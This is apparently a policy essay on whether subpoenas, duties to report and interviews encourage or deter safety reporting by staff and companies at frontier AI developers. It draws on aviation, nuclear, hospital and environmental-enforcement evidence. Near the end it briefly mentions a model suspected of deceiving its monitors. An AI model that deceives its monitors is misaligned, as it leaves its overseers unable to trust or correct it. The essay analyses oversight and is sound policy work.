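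The discount for confessing has to be large when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 30%, confessing must cut the penalty by at least 70%, and if the chance is 10%, by at least 90%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual discounts were often too small. California's SB 53 doesn't guarantee any discount for confessing, though the state's Attorney General could ask for a smaller penalty. A company that expected the same penalty whether it confessed or was caught would expect to lose money by confessing, unless it was certain to be caught.

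A duty to report can strengthen the incentive to report by adding a penalty for silence. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a US law that punishes companies for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release. If a company faced a $10 million penalty for the release and a 15% chance of detection, it would expect to pay $1.5 million by staying silent, which is less than the $2 million cost of confessing. Adding a $5 million penalty for silence would raise the expected payment to $2.25 million, so the company would confess.

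Confessing can also cost a company more than the fine, because investors or customers might use its admission to sue. If this raised the cost of confessing from $2 million to $4 million, a company with a 30% chance of detection would go back to keeping quiet. Investors might also sue if the authority discovered the violation itself, which would bring the cost of being caught to $12 million. But the expected cost of silence would be 30% of that, or $3.6 million, which is still less than $4 million because a silent company has only a 30% chance of facing the lawsuits.

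Kaplow and Shavell suggest other reasons why real offenders stay silent. Some underestimate the chance or size of a penalty, or don't realise they have broken a rule. Others know the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. Both seem plausible in AI, where the rules are new and a developer can keep its best model private.

The chance of detection also depends on the company's own staff, so discouraging employees from reporting could make their employer less likely to confess. If ten people know about a violation and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%, high enough for the company to confess. If fear of an investigation cut each person's chance to 2%, the combined chance would fall to 18%, and the company would keep quiet. Inspections could make up for this. If inspectors had a separate 10% chance of finding the violation, the total chance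 of detection would be about 26%, and the company would confess again.

### Fear of prosecution

The few AI employees with reason to fear prosecution may know the most. Someone who falsified a test result, for example, can describe exactly how it happened. If an authority starts questioning people under oath, these employees may stop talking even informally, because prosecutors could compare their informal statements with their later testimony.

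Use immunity removes most of this fear, but it can give a potential volunteer a reason to wait. Suppose an engineer who copied confidential files as evidence thinks there is a 10% chance of prosecution after volunteering and a 1% chance after testifying under immunity. If prosecution would cost the engineer $2 million, waiting for a subpoena reduces the expected loss by $180,000. An authority known for granting immunity might therefore receive fewer voluntary reports, although it might eventually get the same information.

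The authority could avoid this by offering people who come forward early at least as good a deal as it offers people it subpoenas. Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports this. They think a confession should reduce the penalty more when investigators have less evidence.

Existing programmes often do more for employees whose company confesses than for those who come forward alone. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that corporate reporting schemes often shield the employees involved as well as reducing the company's penalty. Schemes for employees who report are rare and have no systematic way of dealing with the company's penalty. An employee who helped to falsify a result may therefore be safest if they can persuade the company to confess. This is little use if the managers who would decide also ordered the falsification.

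### Lawyers and missing records

A company that expects a subpoena has good reason to let its lawyers control what information it releases. The lawyers might tell staff to send every question from an official to the legal department, and tell managers not to put doubts about safety in writing. Because the lawyers represent the company, employees who follow this advice may protect the company's interests but harm their own.

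Some of these effects could occur even without compulsion. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined voluntary reviews in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own framework. They think legal teams might need to oversee which documents the reviewer sees, and they list self-censorship by employees as a risk. They also cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't shared with senior management. Employees are probably more likely to do this if no manager or company lawyer is in the room and the reviewer has no power to punish them.

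When staff write less down, violations are harder to find, so the company has less reason to confess. Suppose the authority inspects half of all companies and finds 60% of the violations there. A violator then has a 30% chance of being caught, which is high enough that it confesses, at a cost of $2 million. If staff stop recording their concerns and inspectors find only 30% of violations, the chance falls to 15% and the company keeps quiet. Missing records also hurt the company's own researchers, because someone who joins the team a year later can't find out why their predecessors dropped a test.

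One remedy would be a law that stops authorities and private litigants from using a company's internal analysis of a mistake against the company or the people who wrote it. US law similarly protects some hospital safety analyses but leaves the patient's ordinary medical records available. A rule for AI could protect a team's written discussion of why it missed a test, while leaving test logs, release approvals and access records open to inspectors.

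The law would need to define the protected records narrowly, or a company could label every damaging email a safety analysis. It would also need to require companies to keep the unprotected records, so that an inspector could still discover that a test never took place. But investigators would lose some evidence of whether managers skipped the test deliberately. Losing that evidence seems reasonable for honest mistakes but not for deliberate violations, so the protection should probably not apply if investigators can show from other evidence that the violation was deliberate.

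### Loss of confidentiality

An employee may trust an official with a secret but not everyone who might later read the official's file. Compelled testimony can appear in a committee's report, a court case or a leak to a journalist. If a researcher's private answers end up in a newspaper, colleagues who were thinking of contacting the same authority may decide against it.

Companies have similar worries about trade secrets and security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. That count covers third parties in general, so it is weak evidence of how often regulators leak, but a developer can reasonably worry about who will hold a description of its training methods. Homewood and colleagues suggest precautions used in other industries, such as letting reviewers read sensitive documents only in a secure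 room and logging every file they open.

Lawmakers can also exempt reports from publication, as California does for reports under SB 53. To persuade a company to confess, they may also need to prevent private litigants from using the confession. This could lower the cost of confessing in the earlier example from $4 million back to $2 million. People the company harmed could still sue, but they would have to find their own evidence. This protection is easier to justify for a skipped test that has hurt nobody, because no victims lose their best evidence.

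Secrecy also prevents customers, researchers and other developers from learning from a published account of a failure. An authority could publish an anonymised summary, but there are so few large AI developers that readers might easily guess which one was involved. Delaying the summary or combining several incidents would make guessing harder.

### Resentment at being controlled

People might also resent compulsion and become less willing to help. *Distrust* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) tested this in a laboratory. In each pair of participants, one, the agent, received 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received double that number. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum gift or leave the agent free to give nothing.

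Many agents were generous unless the principal tried to control them by setting a minimum. Selfish agents would have given nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so setting one should have increased what the principal received. When the available minimum was 5 points, agents gave about 25 points on average if the principal trusted them and set no minimum, and about 12 if the principal set it. When it was 10 points, they gave about 23 and 17.5. When it was 20 points, the two averages were nearly equal, because the higher minimum made up for the lost goodwill. Most principals chose not to control their agents.

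If AI employees behave similarly, a weak demand for information might be worse than a thorough one or none at all. Suppose an official requires an engineer to say whether the company ran a particular test. A resentful engineer might truthfully answer no and not mention that the company had skipped two others. In a friendly conversation, the engineer might have disclosed all three skipped tests. A demand for the records of every promised test would also reveal all three, whether or not the engineer wanted to help.

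Sliwka (2007) offers an explanation based on social norms, in which some people are conformists who behave well if they believe most others do. An employer who chooses control reveals her pessimism about how other people behave, and the conformists may then become selfish. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would always report a danger, 20 never would, and 60 would do what they believed most of their colleagues did. If a wave of subpoenas convinced those 60 that hardly anyone reported voluntarily, the number willing to report would fall from 80 to 20.

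This explanation is less convincing for AI than for an ordinary workplace, because it requires the authority to know something about employees' behaviour that the employees don't. AI researchers who talk in group chats and at dinners probably understand their colleagues much better than a regulator does. They might also read a subpoena as distrust of their employer, which some of them share.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but often smaller than Falk and Kosfeld found. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated parts of the experiment four times with 476 participants and largely confirmed that control reduced generosity, but usually not by enough to outweigh the benefit of the minimum. In another experiment, participants could make informal agreements. The effect appeared again, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. An authority might therefore reduce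 resentment by accepting obligations of its own, such as a deadline for responding to what employees say and a penalty for officials who leak it.

No participant in these experiments was deciding whether to report a possible catastrophe. An engineer who believes that a model could kill people is unlikely to keep quiet out of resentment toward a heavy-handed official. Resentment seems more likely to matter for small concerns, such as a slightly odd test result, which people mention mainly out of goodwill. Losing these reports could still do harm, because a small concern is sometimes the earliest sign of a serious problem.

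### Willing witnesses

Some employees want to talk but need a reason that their employer and colleagues will accept. A friendly subpoena can provide one:

1. The employee's lawyer tells a committee that their client could answer questions on a certain subject, without revealing any secrets.
2. The committee issues a subpoena.
3. The employee notifies the company, if the confidentiality agreement requires it.
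4. The employee testifies, and can truthfully tell colleagues that the law left no choice.

Something similar happened in October 2019, when House committees were investigating President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The State Department told Marie Yovanovitch, its employee and a former ambassador to Ukraine, not to attend a voluntary interview. The House Intelligence Committee subpoenaed her, and she testified.

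A friendly subpoena helps people who are ready to speak under their own names, but not those who need to stay anonymous. The initial contact to arrange the subpoena may have less legal protection than the testimony, so a lawyer should make it. Waiting for a subpoena may also cost the employee an SEC award.

A duty to report could offer similar cover to many employees at once. When reporting is optional, colleagues may suspect that anyone who does it bears a grudge. Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees bear a grudge, and five of them report a violation, as do five of the other 90. Half of those who report have a grudge, so the suspicion is reasonable. Now suppose a legal duty leads eight of the ten and 60 of the 90 to report. Only about 12% of those who report have a grudge, so a manager who sees a report has much less reason to see it as disloyal.

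This works only if most people obey the duty. If nearly everyone ignored it, the few who reported would look just as disloyal as before, and their colleagues would also have an offence to hide.

### Questioning everyone

An authority could instead interview everyone who worked on a model. Suppose it interviews all 200 people separately, for half an hour each, with the same questions, and one of them describes a skipped test. If that person had volunteered the information, they would have had to arrange a call or meeting, and the company might have noticed. But when everyone has met the officials, the company can't tell from the meetings who told them. If it knows nothing else, it can give each person only a 0.5% chance of being the source.

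The protection is weaker if only ten people knew about the test, since the company can rule out the other 190. But it may not be able to tell whether any of the ten spoke, particularly if the authority also asked for the records of every test.

Interviews also reach people who would never volunteer information. An employee who knows about a violation can keep quiet without lying, but if asked about it directly, they can hide it only by lying or refusing to answer. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of volunteering the information and a 30% chance of answering honestly in a private interview, interviewing them all raises the chance that the authority hears about the test from 40% to 97%. A company that expected this would have a strong incentive to confess before the interviews began, though it could also use the time to coach its staff.

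Baker and colleagues recommend regular in-person contact between officials and employees, partly to counter attempts to suppress whistleblowing. They would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed range of subjects to protect other secrets. They also suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told the authority. This could be very useful because an engineer may know a test never happened but not that the company claimed to have run it.

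Interviewing everyone who worked on a large model is feasible. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers about several models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Interviewing each Gemini contributor for half an hour would take 627 hours, or about two weeks for a team of ten interviewers. These counts probably leave out some people who could know about a violation, such as staff who maintain data centres. Interviews would also work less well if a company restricted knowledge of a violation to a few carefully chosen people, or if AI systems took over so much of the work that few employees knew what was happening.

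The way officials conduct interviews could easily reveal who gave them useful information. If most interviews last half an hour and one lasts three hours, the company will suspect that employee. If officials call back only the three people who told them something useful, the company will suspect all three. If officials also called back 12 others, then as far as the company could tell, each of the 15 would have a 20% chance of being one of the three.

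Regular interviews could still reduce the number of unprompted reports. If officials interview staff every three months, an engineer who would have reported a skipped test in January may decide to wait for the March interview. The authority would get the same information, but perhaps after the company had released the model.

### What would the engineer do?

The first row below repeats the earlier calculation for the engineer who learns of a skipped test, assuming a 60% chance of losing a year's pay and a 50% chance that the authority acts. The other rows change only the risks, and those chances are guesses.

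| What the engineer does | Chance of retaliation | Chance of prosecution, costing $2 million | Expected loss | Value the engineer must place on action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers the information | 60% | None | $334,000 | $668,000 |
| Testifies under a friendly subpoena | 40% | None | $223,000 | $446,000 |
| Answers honestly in an interview, as one of 200 | 10% | None | $56,000 | $111,000 |
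| Volunteers after copying files | 60% | 10% | $534,000 | $1.07 million |
| Testifies under immunity after copying files | 40% | 1% | $243,000 | $486,000 |

An engineer who would give up $500,000 to see the problem fixed would not volunteer a report, but would welcome a subpoena. One who would give up only $200,000 would speak only in an interview. In both cases, compulsion gives the authority a report it would not otherwise have received.

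An engineer who would give up $800,000 would have volunteered without compulsion, so compulsion can do harm by discouraging them. For example, if a subpoenaed colleague lost their job after testifying, the engineer might conclude that the chance of retaliation is 80%. Volunteering would then make sense only for someone willing to give up at least $891,000, so the engineer would keep quiet. The overall effect depends on how many employees are near each threshold, which nobody has measured.

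### How could evidence settle it?

Compulsion should lead companies to self-report more if it raises the expected penalty for silence by more than it raises the cost of confessing. With a $10 million penalty, raising the chance of detection from 15% to 30% raises the expected penalty from $1.5 million to $3 million, which should bring more confessions as long as confessing still costs less than $3 million. Researchers could test this by comparing periods or places with similar inspections but different rules on whether private litigants can use a company's confession.

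For individuals, the effect should depend on how the authority uses its powers.

| Condition | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority uses people's answers to punish them | People who took part in violations report less | They report as often as before |
| The company learns who answered, and some of them suffer for it | Their colleagues report less | Colleagues report as often as before |
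| Confidentiality agreements or fear of seeming disloyal are the main obstacles | Subpoenas and duties bring out more information | People reveal no more than in informal conversations |
| The authority questions everyone privately | It learns more, though unprompted reports may fall | Interviews reveal only what volunteers had already reported |
| The authority makes narrow demands that show distrust | People answer the question and add little | They mention as many other concerns as before |

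Counting voluntary reports would not be enough to test these predictions. A friendly subpoena compels testimony from someone who was already willing to speak, so the number of voluntary reports can fall without the authority losing any information. Reports can also fall because companies are breaking fewer rules.

Random audits would help to separate these explanations. Suppose an authority gains new powers, and voluntary reports fall from 40 a year to 30. If random audits find problems with 10% of safety tests both before and after the change, employees are probably reporting a smaller share of problems. If the rate falls from 10% to 7.5%, there is a quarter less to report, which would explain the whole decline. Without the audits, the authority could not tell whether its new powers had frightened employees or made the companies safer.

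## Did compulsion reduce safety reporting in aviation, nuclear power and medicine?

Older industries have tested some of these predictions, though rarely with the independent audits needed to settle them. A duty to report and punishment for what people report could have opposite effects, but laws often change both at once. Aviation has the most useful figures. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report their mistakes and promised not to punish them for the mistakes they reported, while the Netherlands was prosecuting three controllers over a mistake.

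### How the US separates reports from punishment

In December 1974 an airliner hit a hill while approaching Washington, killing 92 people. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to the space agency NASA, which can't punish pilots.

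The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no record of the name.
4. It adds the anonymised report to a public database and warns the FAA of urgent hazards.

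The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them. If it discovers a violation another way, the reporter can produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record the violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

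Reporting to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary, yet the system has received over two million reports. Protecting people from penalties can therefore bring in many reports without a duty to report, though some pilots probably file mainly because they suspect the FAA has already noticed their mistake.

People can also keep reporting voluntarily when some reports are mandatory. The UK's mandatory scheme had been developing for 30 years by 2007 (Paylor, 2007). In 1993 British Airways added a confidential programme about human error, run independently of its pilots' managers. According to Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a report for the Dutch parliament, most of the reports it received were of kinds the mandatory scheme did not require.

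### Denmark's compulsory reports

Denmark relied on voluntary reports in the 1990s. In 1997 freedom of information law forced its aviation authority to disclose what the reports contained, and by 1998 the authority was receiving half as many as in 1996. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, gives no other explanation for the fall. Disclosure seems the most likely cause, since reporting was not yet compulsory.

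Denmark's 2001 law made incident reporting compulsory and confidential. Anyone who fails to report an incident can be fined. Anyone who reports within 72 hours is protected from prosecution and from discipline by their employer, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. An official who reveals the reporter's identity commits an offence. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an article in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes these rules.

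The law also gives people a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps their immunity only by reporting it too. Suppose punishment would cost the controller $10,000, reporting would cost $500 in time and embarrassment, and there is a 30% chance that the pilot will report. Silence would then cost the controller $3,000 on average, plus any fine for not reporting, so reporting is cheaper. Unlike in the volunteer's dilemma, people have more reason to report when a colleague is likely to do so.

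Air traffic controllers' reports of losses of separation, in which aircraft come too close together, roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, according to Hudson. GAIN, an international aviation safety network, described a much larger increase in air traffic control reports, from about 15 a year to more than 900. Hudson explains that controllers had previously reported only losses of separation, while the 980 reports in the first year included many kinds of event that nobody had reported before.

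Pilots' reports rose by more than 75% under Denmark's mandatory reporting system, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The increase seems to have lasted, since Denmark's aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year up to March 2007.

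Several other changes may have contributed. The air traffic service briefed its controllers extensively, set up a department with six investigators and recording specialists, introduced electronic forms, and told people what became of their reports. A controller who had thought reporting was pointless might have started doing it because of the feedback alone.

The duty may have added very few reports. Suppose the authority received 100 pilots' reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, and the number stayed at 50 until the new law. A 75% increase would bring it to about 88, still below the 1996 level, so restoring confidentiality could explain the whole increase. This is speculative, because the 1998 figure covers all reports, not only pilots', and the number may have recovered before 2001. Still, the duty's effect is hard to separate from the effects of confidentiality and immunity, because all three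 arrived together.

### The Dutch prosecutions

On 10 December 1998, controllers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Boeing 767 for take-off while a truck was towing a 747 across the runway. The 767's crew saw them and stopped in time. Brüggen and Smeitink (2014) write that the captain told the aviation police. Prosecutors charged three controllers with providing air traffic control dangerously. According to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022), the first court acquitted one and fined the other two, and in 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence.

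The case is famous in aviation because controllers' reports are said to have halved. Moxon, in a trade magazine, attributed the 50% figure to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. The original numbers appear in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, which describes the practices of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic service. They count reported incidents that air traffic control caused.

| Year | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
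|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 45 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 45 |

Reports fell 42% from 2000 to 2002. The total fall could have been larger if the prosecution had already discouraged some reports in 2000, but the guide has no earlier figures.

These are small numbers, and chance could explain part of the fall. If reports arrived at random at a constant rate, two given years would differ by as much as 45 and 26 only about 2% of the time. A gap that large would be more common between the highest and lowest of five years.

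Reports may also have fallen because controllers caused fewer incidents. After the near miss, LVNL made 23 recommendations about equipment, staffing and communication, some of which may have worked. The return to 45 reports in 2004 counts against this explanation, but not decisively, because by then LVNL had begun asking controllers to report runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. That could have raised the number of reports even if controllers were still afraid.

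Reporting recovered two years before Dutch law protected people who filed reports. Either the fear of prosecution faded by itself, or LVNL's efforts to change the law reassured its staff. LVNL was campaigning for legal protection, so it had an interest in showing that prosecution did harm.

Houtman (2009), who had spent about 20 years in the aviation police before joining LVNL, concluded from 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires that more forceful prosecution had reduced willingness to report in some fields (*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*). People's accounts of their own willingness are weaker evidence than a count of reports, but such counts are rare. LVNL (2024) called its own case still one of the only reported examples in air traffic control. In 2004 a Eurocontrol official said there had been no similar fall across Europe, according to Flight International.

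Dutch reporting was voluntary at the time, so the case can't show whether a duty to report discourages reporting. The police heard about the incident from the captain rather than the controllers, so a promise to ignore controllers' own reports would not have prevented the prosecution. LVNL thought prosecutors should have charged the organisation instead of its employees, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024). Charging LVNL might have frightened the staff less while still giving it a reason to fix its procedures.

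| Case | Duty to report | Risk to the reporter | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1996–98 | No | Authority had to reveal what reports contained | Fell by half |
| Denmark, after 2001 | Yes | Confidentiality and immunity | Losses of separation about tripled; pilots' reports up over 75% |
| Netherlands, 2000–02 | No | Prosecution of three controllers | Fell by 42% |
| Netherlands, 2002–04 | No | No new legal protection | Returned to the 2000 level |

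None of these cases combines a new duty to report with a continuing risk of punishment, the combination most likely to frighten an AI employee. The table fits the view that exposure and punishment reduce reporting, but it can't show whether a duty to report also reduces it.

The Netherlands later combined a duty to report with legal protection for people who do. Unless there was gross negligence, prosecutors will not charge anyone over an unintentional violation they learned of only through a mandatory report. If they do prosecute, they can't use the report as evidence against its author, but they can use it against other people. LVNL now analyses about 2,000 reports a year, which it credits to the law and its regular meetings with prosecutors. This figure covers far more than the incidents in the earlier counts.

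### Why investigators keep interviews from the police

Air accident investigators can sometimes compel people to talk without helping anyone to punish them. UK investigators may summon a witness and require answers, as Singh (2016) explained in *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor*. The investigators' purpose is to prevent accidents, and the law forbids them to apportion blame.

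The international rule is in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Paragraph 5.12 bars states from releasing witness statements, cockpit recordings and certain other records for any purpose except investigating accidents, unless the justice authorities decide that the value of disclosure outweighs the harm to the current investigation or future ones. A note to the rule explains that people may no longer speak openly to investigators if their words could later be used against them.

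The English High Court applied this test after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during the Shoreham air show in August 2015, killing eleven people. The pilot survived. The police had already taken about 330 statements, but they also wanted material from the air accident investigators: what the pilot had told them, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of later tests.

The court refused to release the pilot's statements. It thought that releasing them would deter people from speaking candidly to investigators, and would be unfair because investigators can compel answers. It also refused to release the test results, since the police could hire their own experts. But it released the film. The cameras had recorded the flight whether or not the pilot later cooperated, so releasing the film was much less likely to make future witnesses hold back.

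The ruling protects candour without stopping a prosecution. A jury saw the film and acquitted the pilot in March 2019. According to a later High Court judgment, the court had allowed the police to use the film only for the criminal case, and they broke its order by keeping copies. The court then refused to give a coroner investigating the deaths protected material that the trial had already made public, according to UK Inquest Law Blog's *A Coroner may not use protected material from an aircrash investigation*.

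The court was predicting how witnesses would react. Nobody had counted how many became less candid after an earlier disclosure, and counting them would be difficult because an investigator rarely knows what a witness left out. The prediction is plausible, but the Danish and Dutch figures are better evidence.

The separation is also incomplete, because investigators publish their conclusions. In 2014, a Swiss prosecutor used a public accident report to charge an air traffic controller, according to an article on SKYbrary. Even if a witness's interview stays secret, the published report can harm them by describing what they did.

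### Secrecy for volunteered nuclear reports

US nuclear operators must report certain events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which publishes most of these reports. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which investigates problems at plants and shares the lessons with other plants. The institute voluntarily gave its reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC did not publish them without permission.

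The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets the government withhold confidential commercial information. Under a 1974 ruling, information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier.

In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court kept this test for compelled information but created an easier one for volunteered information. The government could withhold volunteered information if the supplier would not normally release it to the public. The institute's reports met the easier test, so the NRC could keep them secret.

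The court reasoned that a company can stop volunteering information if the government publishes it, but can't lawfully stop complying with an order. Publication might still make compelled information less reliable, for example if companies answered more grudgingly, and the old test took account of that risk.

Critical Mass objected that the NRC could have compelled the institute's reports, and that an agency and an industry might call information voluntary just to keep it from the public. The majority replied that the act did not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Four of the eleven judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Critical Mass's objection seems strong where an agency can already demand what it needs, because the public then loses access to information that the agency could have obtained anyway.

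The case is weak evidence about behaviour. The NRC had kept its promise of secrecy, so nobody could observe whether the institute would have stopped cooperating if the NRC had broken it.

The Supreme Court removed most of the difference between the two tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A newspaper had asked for data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. The court rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. It did not decide whether that promise is always necessary.

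The 1992 ruling still formally stands, but compelled information can now receive much the same secrecy as volunteered information. If a federal agency promised a frontier developer secrecy, the developer would gain little by handing over its test results before it was ordered to. It might still prefer to volunteer them because it could negotiate the promise first. Agencies must also consider whether releasing a record would cause foreseeable harm, so secrecy isn't automatic in either case.

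### Errors in hospitals

Many US states require hospitals to report serious mistakes, such as operating on the wrong patient. The best evidence on whether hospitals comply comes from two 2012 studies by the inspector general of the US health department. Doctors reviewed the records of a sample of older and disabled patients to find out how often care had harmed them. The inspector general then checked which of these cases of harm hospital staff and hospitals had reported.

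About 12% of the events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only about 1% of all events to the states, or roughly one in twelve of those the law required them to report. Most of the missing events had never entered the hospitals' own reporting systems, which captured only 14% of all harm, so the low rate is not evidence that hospitals deliberately hid events. For 62% of events, staff did not think they needed to report anything.

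This is strong evidence that a duty to report can fail even without much fear, because the reviewers measured the harm independently of the reports. It is weaker evidence on how a duty compares with voluntary reporting, since neither the state systems nor the hospitals' own systems caught most of the harm. A clearer list of reportable events might have helped more than a larger penalty.

Hospital executives expect compulsion to reduce reporting if the reports become public. Weissman and colleagues surveyed senior executives from 203 hospitals in six states for a study published in 2005. Of the executives, 69% thought a mandatory system without confidentiality would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital itself, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These are predictions, and the executives had an interest in avoiding publicity. In states that already made such reports public,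 22% of executives were willing to have their hospital named, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. Executives in those states may have become used to publicity, or the states may always have been more open.

There is also some evidence that fear of blame discourages reporting. In 1996 Amy Edmondson, a researcher who studies teams, compared eight hospital units and found that those with more approachable nurse managers recorded more medication errors. She thought their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. The sample was tiny, but the result is a reason not to treat a low number of reports as a sign of safety.

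### Would this work for AI companies?

Pilots and controllers often report their own mistakes, so they mainly need immunity from the regulator. An engineer at an AI company who reports a skipped test is reporting a decision by their employer, so they mainly need protection from dismissal. The Danish law suits the engineer better than the American system does because it also forbids employers to discipline people for what they report. But the Danish air traffic service can still retrain controllers or remove them from duty for safety reasons. An AI company with a similar power could retaliate against a researcher by taking away their access to its models and giving security as the reason.

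Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain for AI employees. Denmark had more than 6,000 licensed aviation staff in 2003 and received thousands of reports a year, which made any one reporter harder to identify. If only ten people knew about the skipped test, removing the engineer's name from the report would do little to conceal who wrote it.

AI companies also have fewer clearly defined incidents than aviation does. Air traffic controllers know how far apart two aircraft must stay, and investigators can check radar and voice recordings. A skipped test at an AI company is fairly similar, since an investigator can compare the company's published framework with its test logs. A suspicion that a model is deceiving its monitors is more like the harm that hospital staff did not recognise as reportable. A duty to report would probably produce more reports of skipped tests than of suspicious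 model behaviour, even though the behaviour might be more dangerous.

SB 53 partly separates reporting from enforcement, since companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General seeks penalties. But it gives companies no immunity for what they report, and the office can share reports with other state agencies. A law closer to Denmark's would require everyone who knew about the skipped test to report it within 72 hours, fine those who didn't, and protect those who did from dismissal. A manager who skipped the test by mistake could also gain immunity by reporting in time, but one who knowingly ignored a serious danger might lose it for gross negligence.

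## Do inspections and leniency make companies report themselves?

Pilots and nurses mostly report honest mistakes, but a company that broke a rule to save money has little reason to admit it unless it expects to be caught. Environmental and competition authorities have long offered such companies smaller penalties for confessing. In theory, more inspections should bring more confessions, because companies that stay silent are more likely to be caught.

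### The EPA's offer to polluters

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions for escaping the punitive part of a fine. The most important are that the company:

- finds the violation through its own audits or a similar system, rather than through monitoring the law requires;
- discloses it within 21 days, and before the EPA announces an inspection;
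- corrects it, usually within 60 days, and prevents it from happening again;
- has not committed a similar violation at the same facility in the past three years;
- has caused no serious harm.

A company that found the violation by chance can still avoid 75% of the punitive part of the penalty. But every company has to pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

This makes the offer less valuable for violations that saved the company more money. Suppose two violations each carry a $10 million penalty, but the first saved the company $500,000 and the second saved it $6 million. Ignoring other costs, confessing to the first is cheaper on average than staying silent if the chance of detection is above 5%. For the second, the chance has to be above 60%.

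Companies do seem to disclose mainly minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases in the policy's docket from 1994 to 1999. Over 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping, although some of these could matter, such as a failure to report toxic emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico speculated that companies might disclose minor violations to distract the EPA from worse ones.

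According to an article in the National Law Review, more than 10,000 companies and other entities, with nearly 28,000 facilities, had used the policy since 1995. That is a small share of the facilities the EPA regulates. In 2005, about 1,500 of roughly 1.1 million facilities disclosed a violation.

Even so, the EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked the controls to check electronic disclosures for signs of crime or imminent danger, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Audit Policy Update*. An AI office that rewarded self-reporting could also struggle to pick out serious reports if developers sent it hundreds of trivial ones.

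### Do inspected companies confess more?

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) assembled a large dataset to find out which facilities used the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced one of several enforcement measures. These included inspections, enforcement actions and EPA initiatives aimed at a narrow group of facilities, according to an earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*. Larger facilities also disclosed more. Stafford similarly found that facilities that handle hazardous waste were more likely to disclose if they were inspected often.

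These results fit the theory, but inspectors don't choose facilities at random. Suppose 40% of inspected facilities have a violation, compared with 10% of the others, and 5% of violators in each group confess. Then 2% of inspected facilities confess, compared with 0.5% of the others, even though inspections have no effect. Researchers can compare facilities with similar records, but an inspector may have had reasons for a visit that don't appear in the data. Inspections may also increase confessions by teaching managers what the rules require, so that they recognise more violations.

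*Corporate self-policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased use of the policy. The study compared 551 companies that used the policy in 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught breaking the law. This comparison could easily hide an effect, because companies that get caught have often been inspected.

To see how, imagine 1,000 violators, of which inspectors visit 200 often and 800 rarely.

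| | Violators | Confess | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often inspected | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) |
| Rarely inspected | 800 | 40 (5%) | 100 (12.5%) |

Frequent inspection quadruples the chance that a company reports itself. But half of the companies that report themselves are inspected often, and so are half of those that get caught, so a researcher comparing the two groups would see no difference. For this reason, Short and Toffel's result seems more informative than Stretesky's, though neither study is close to an experiment.

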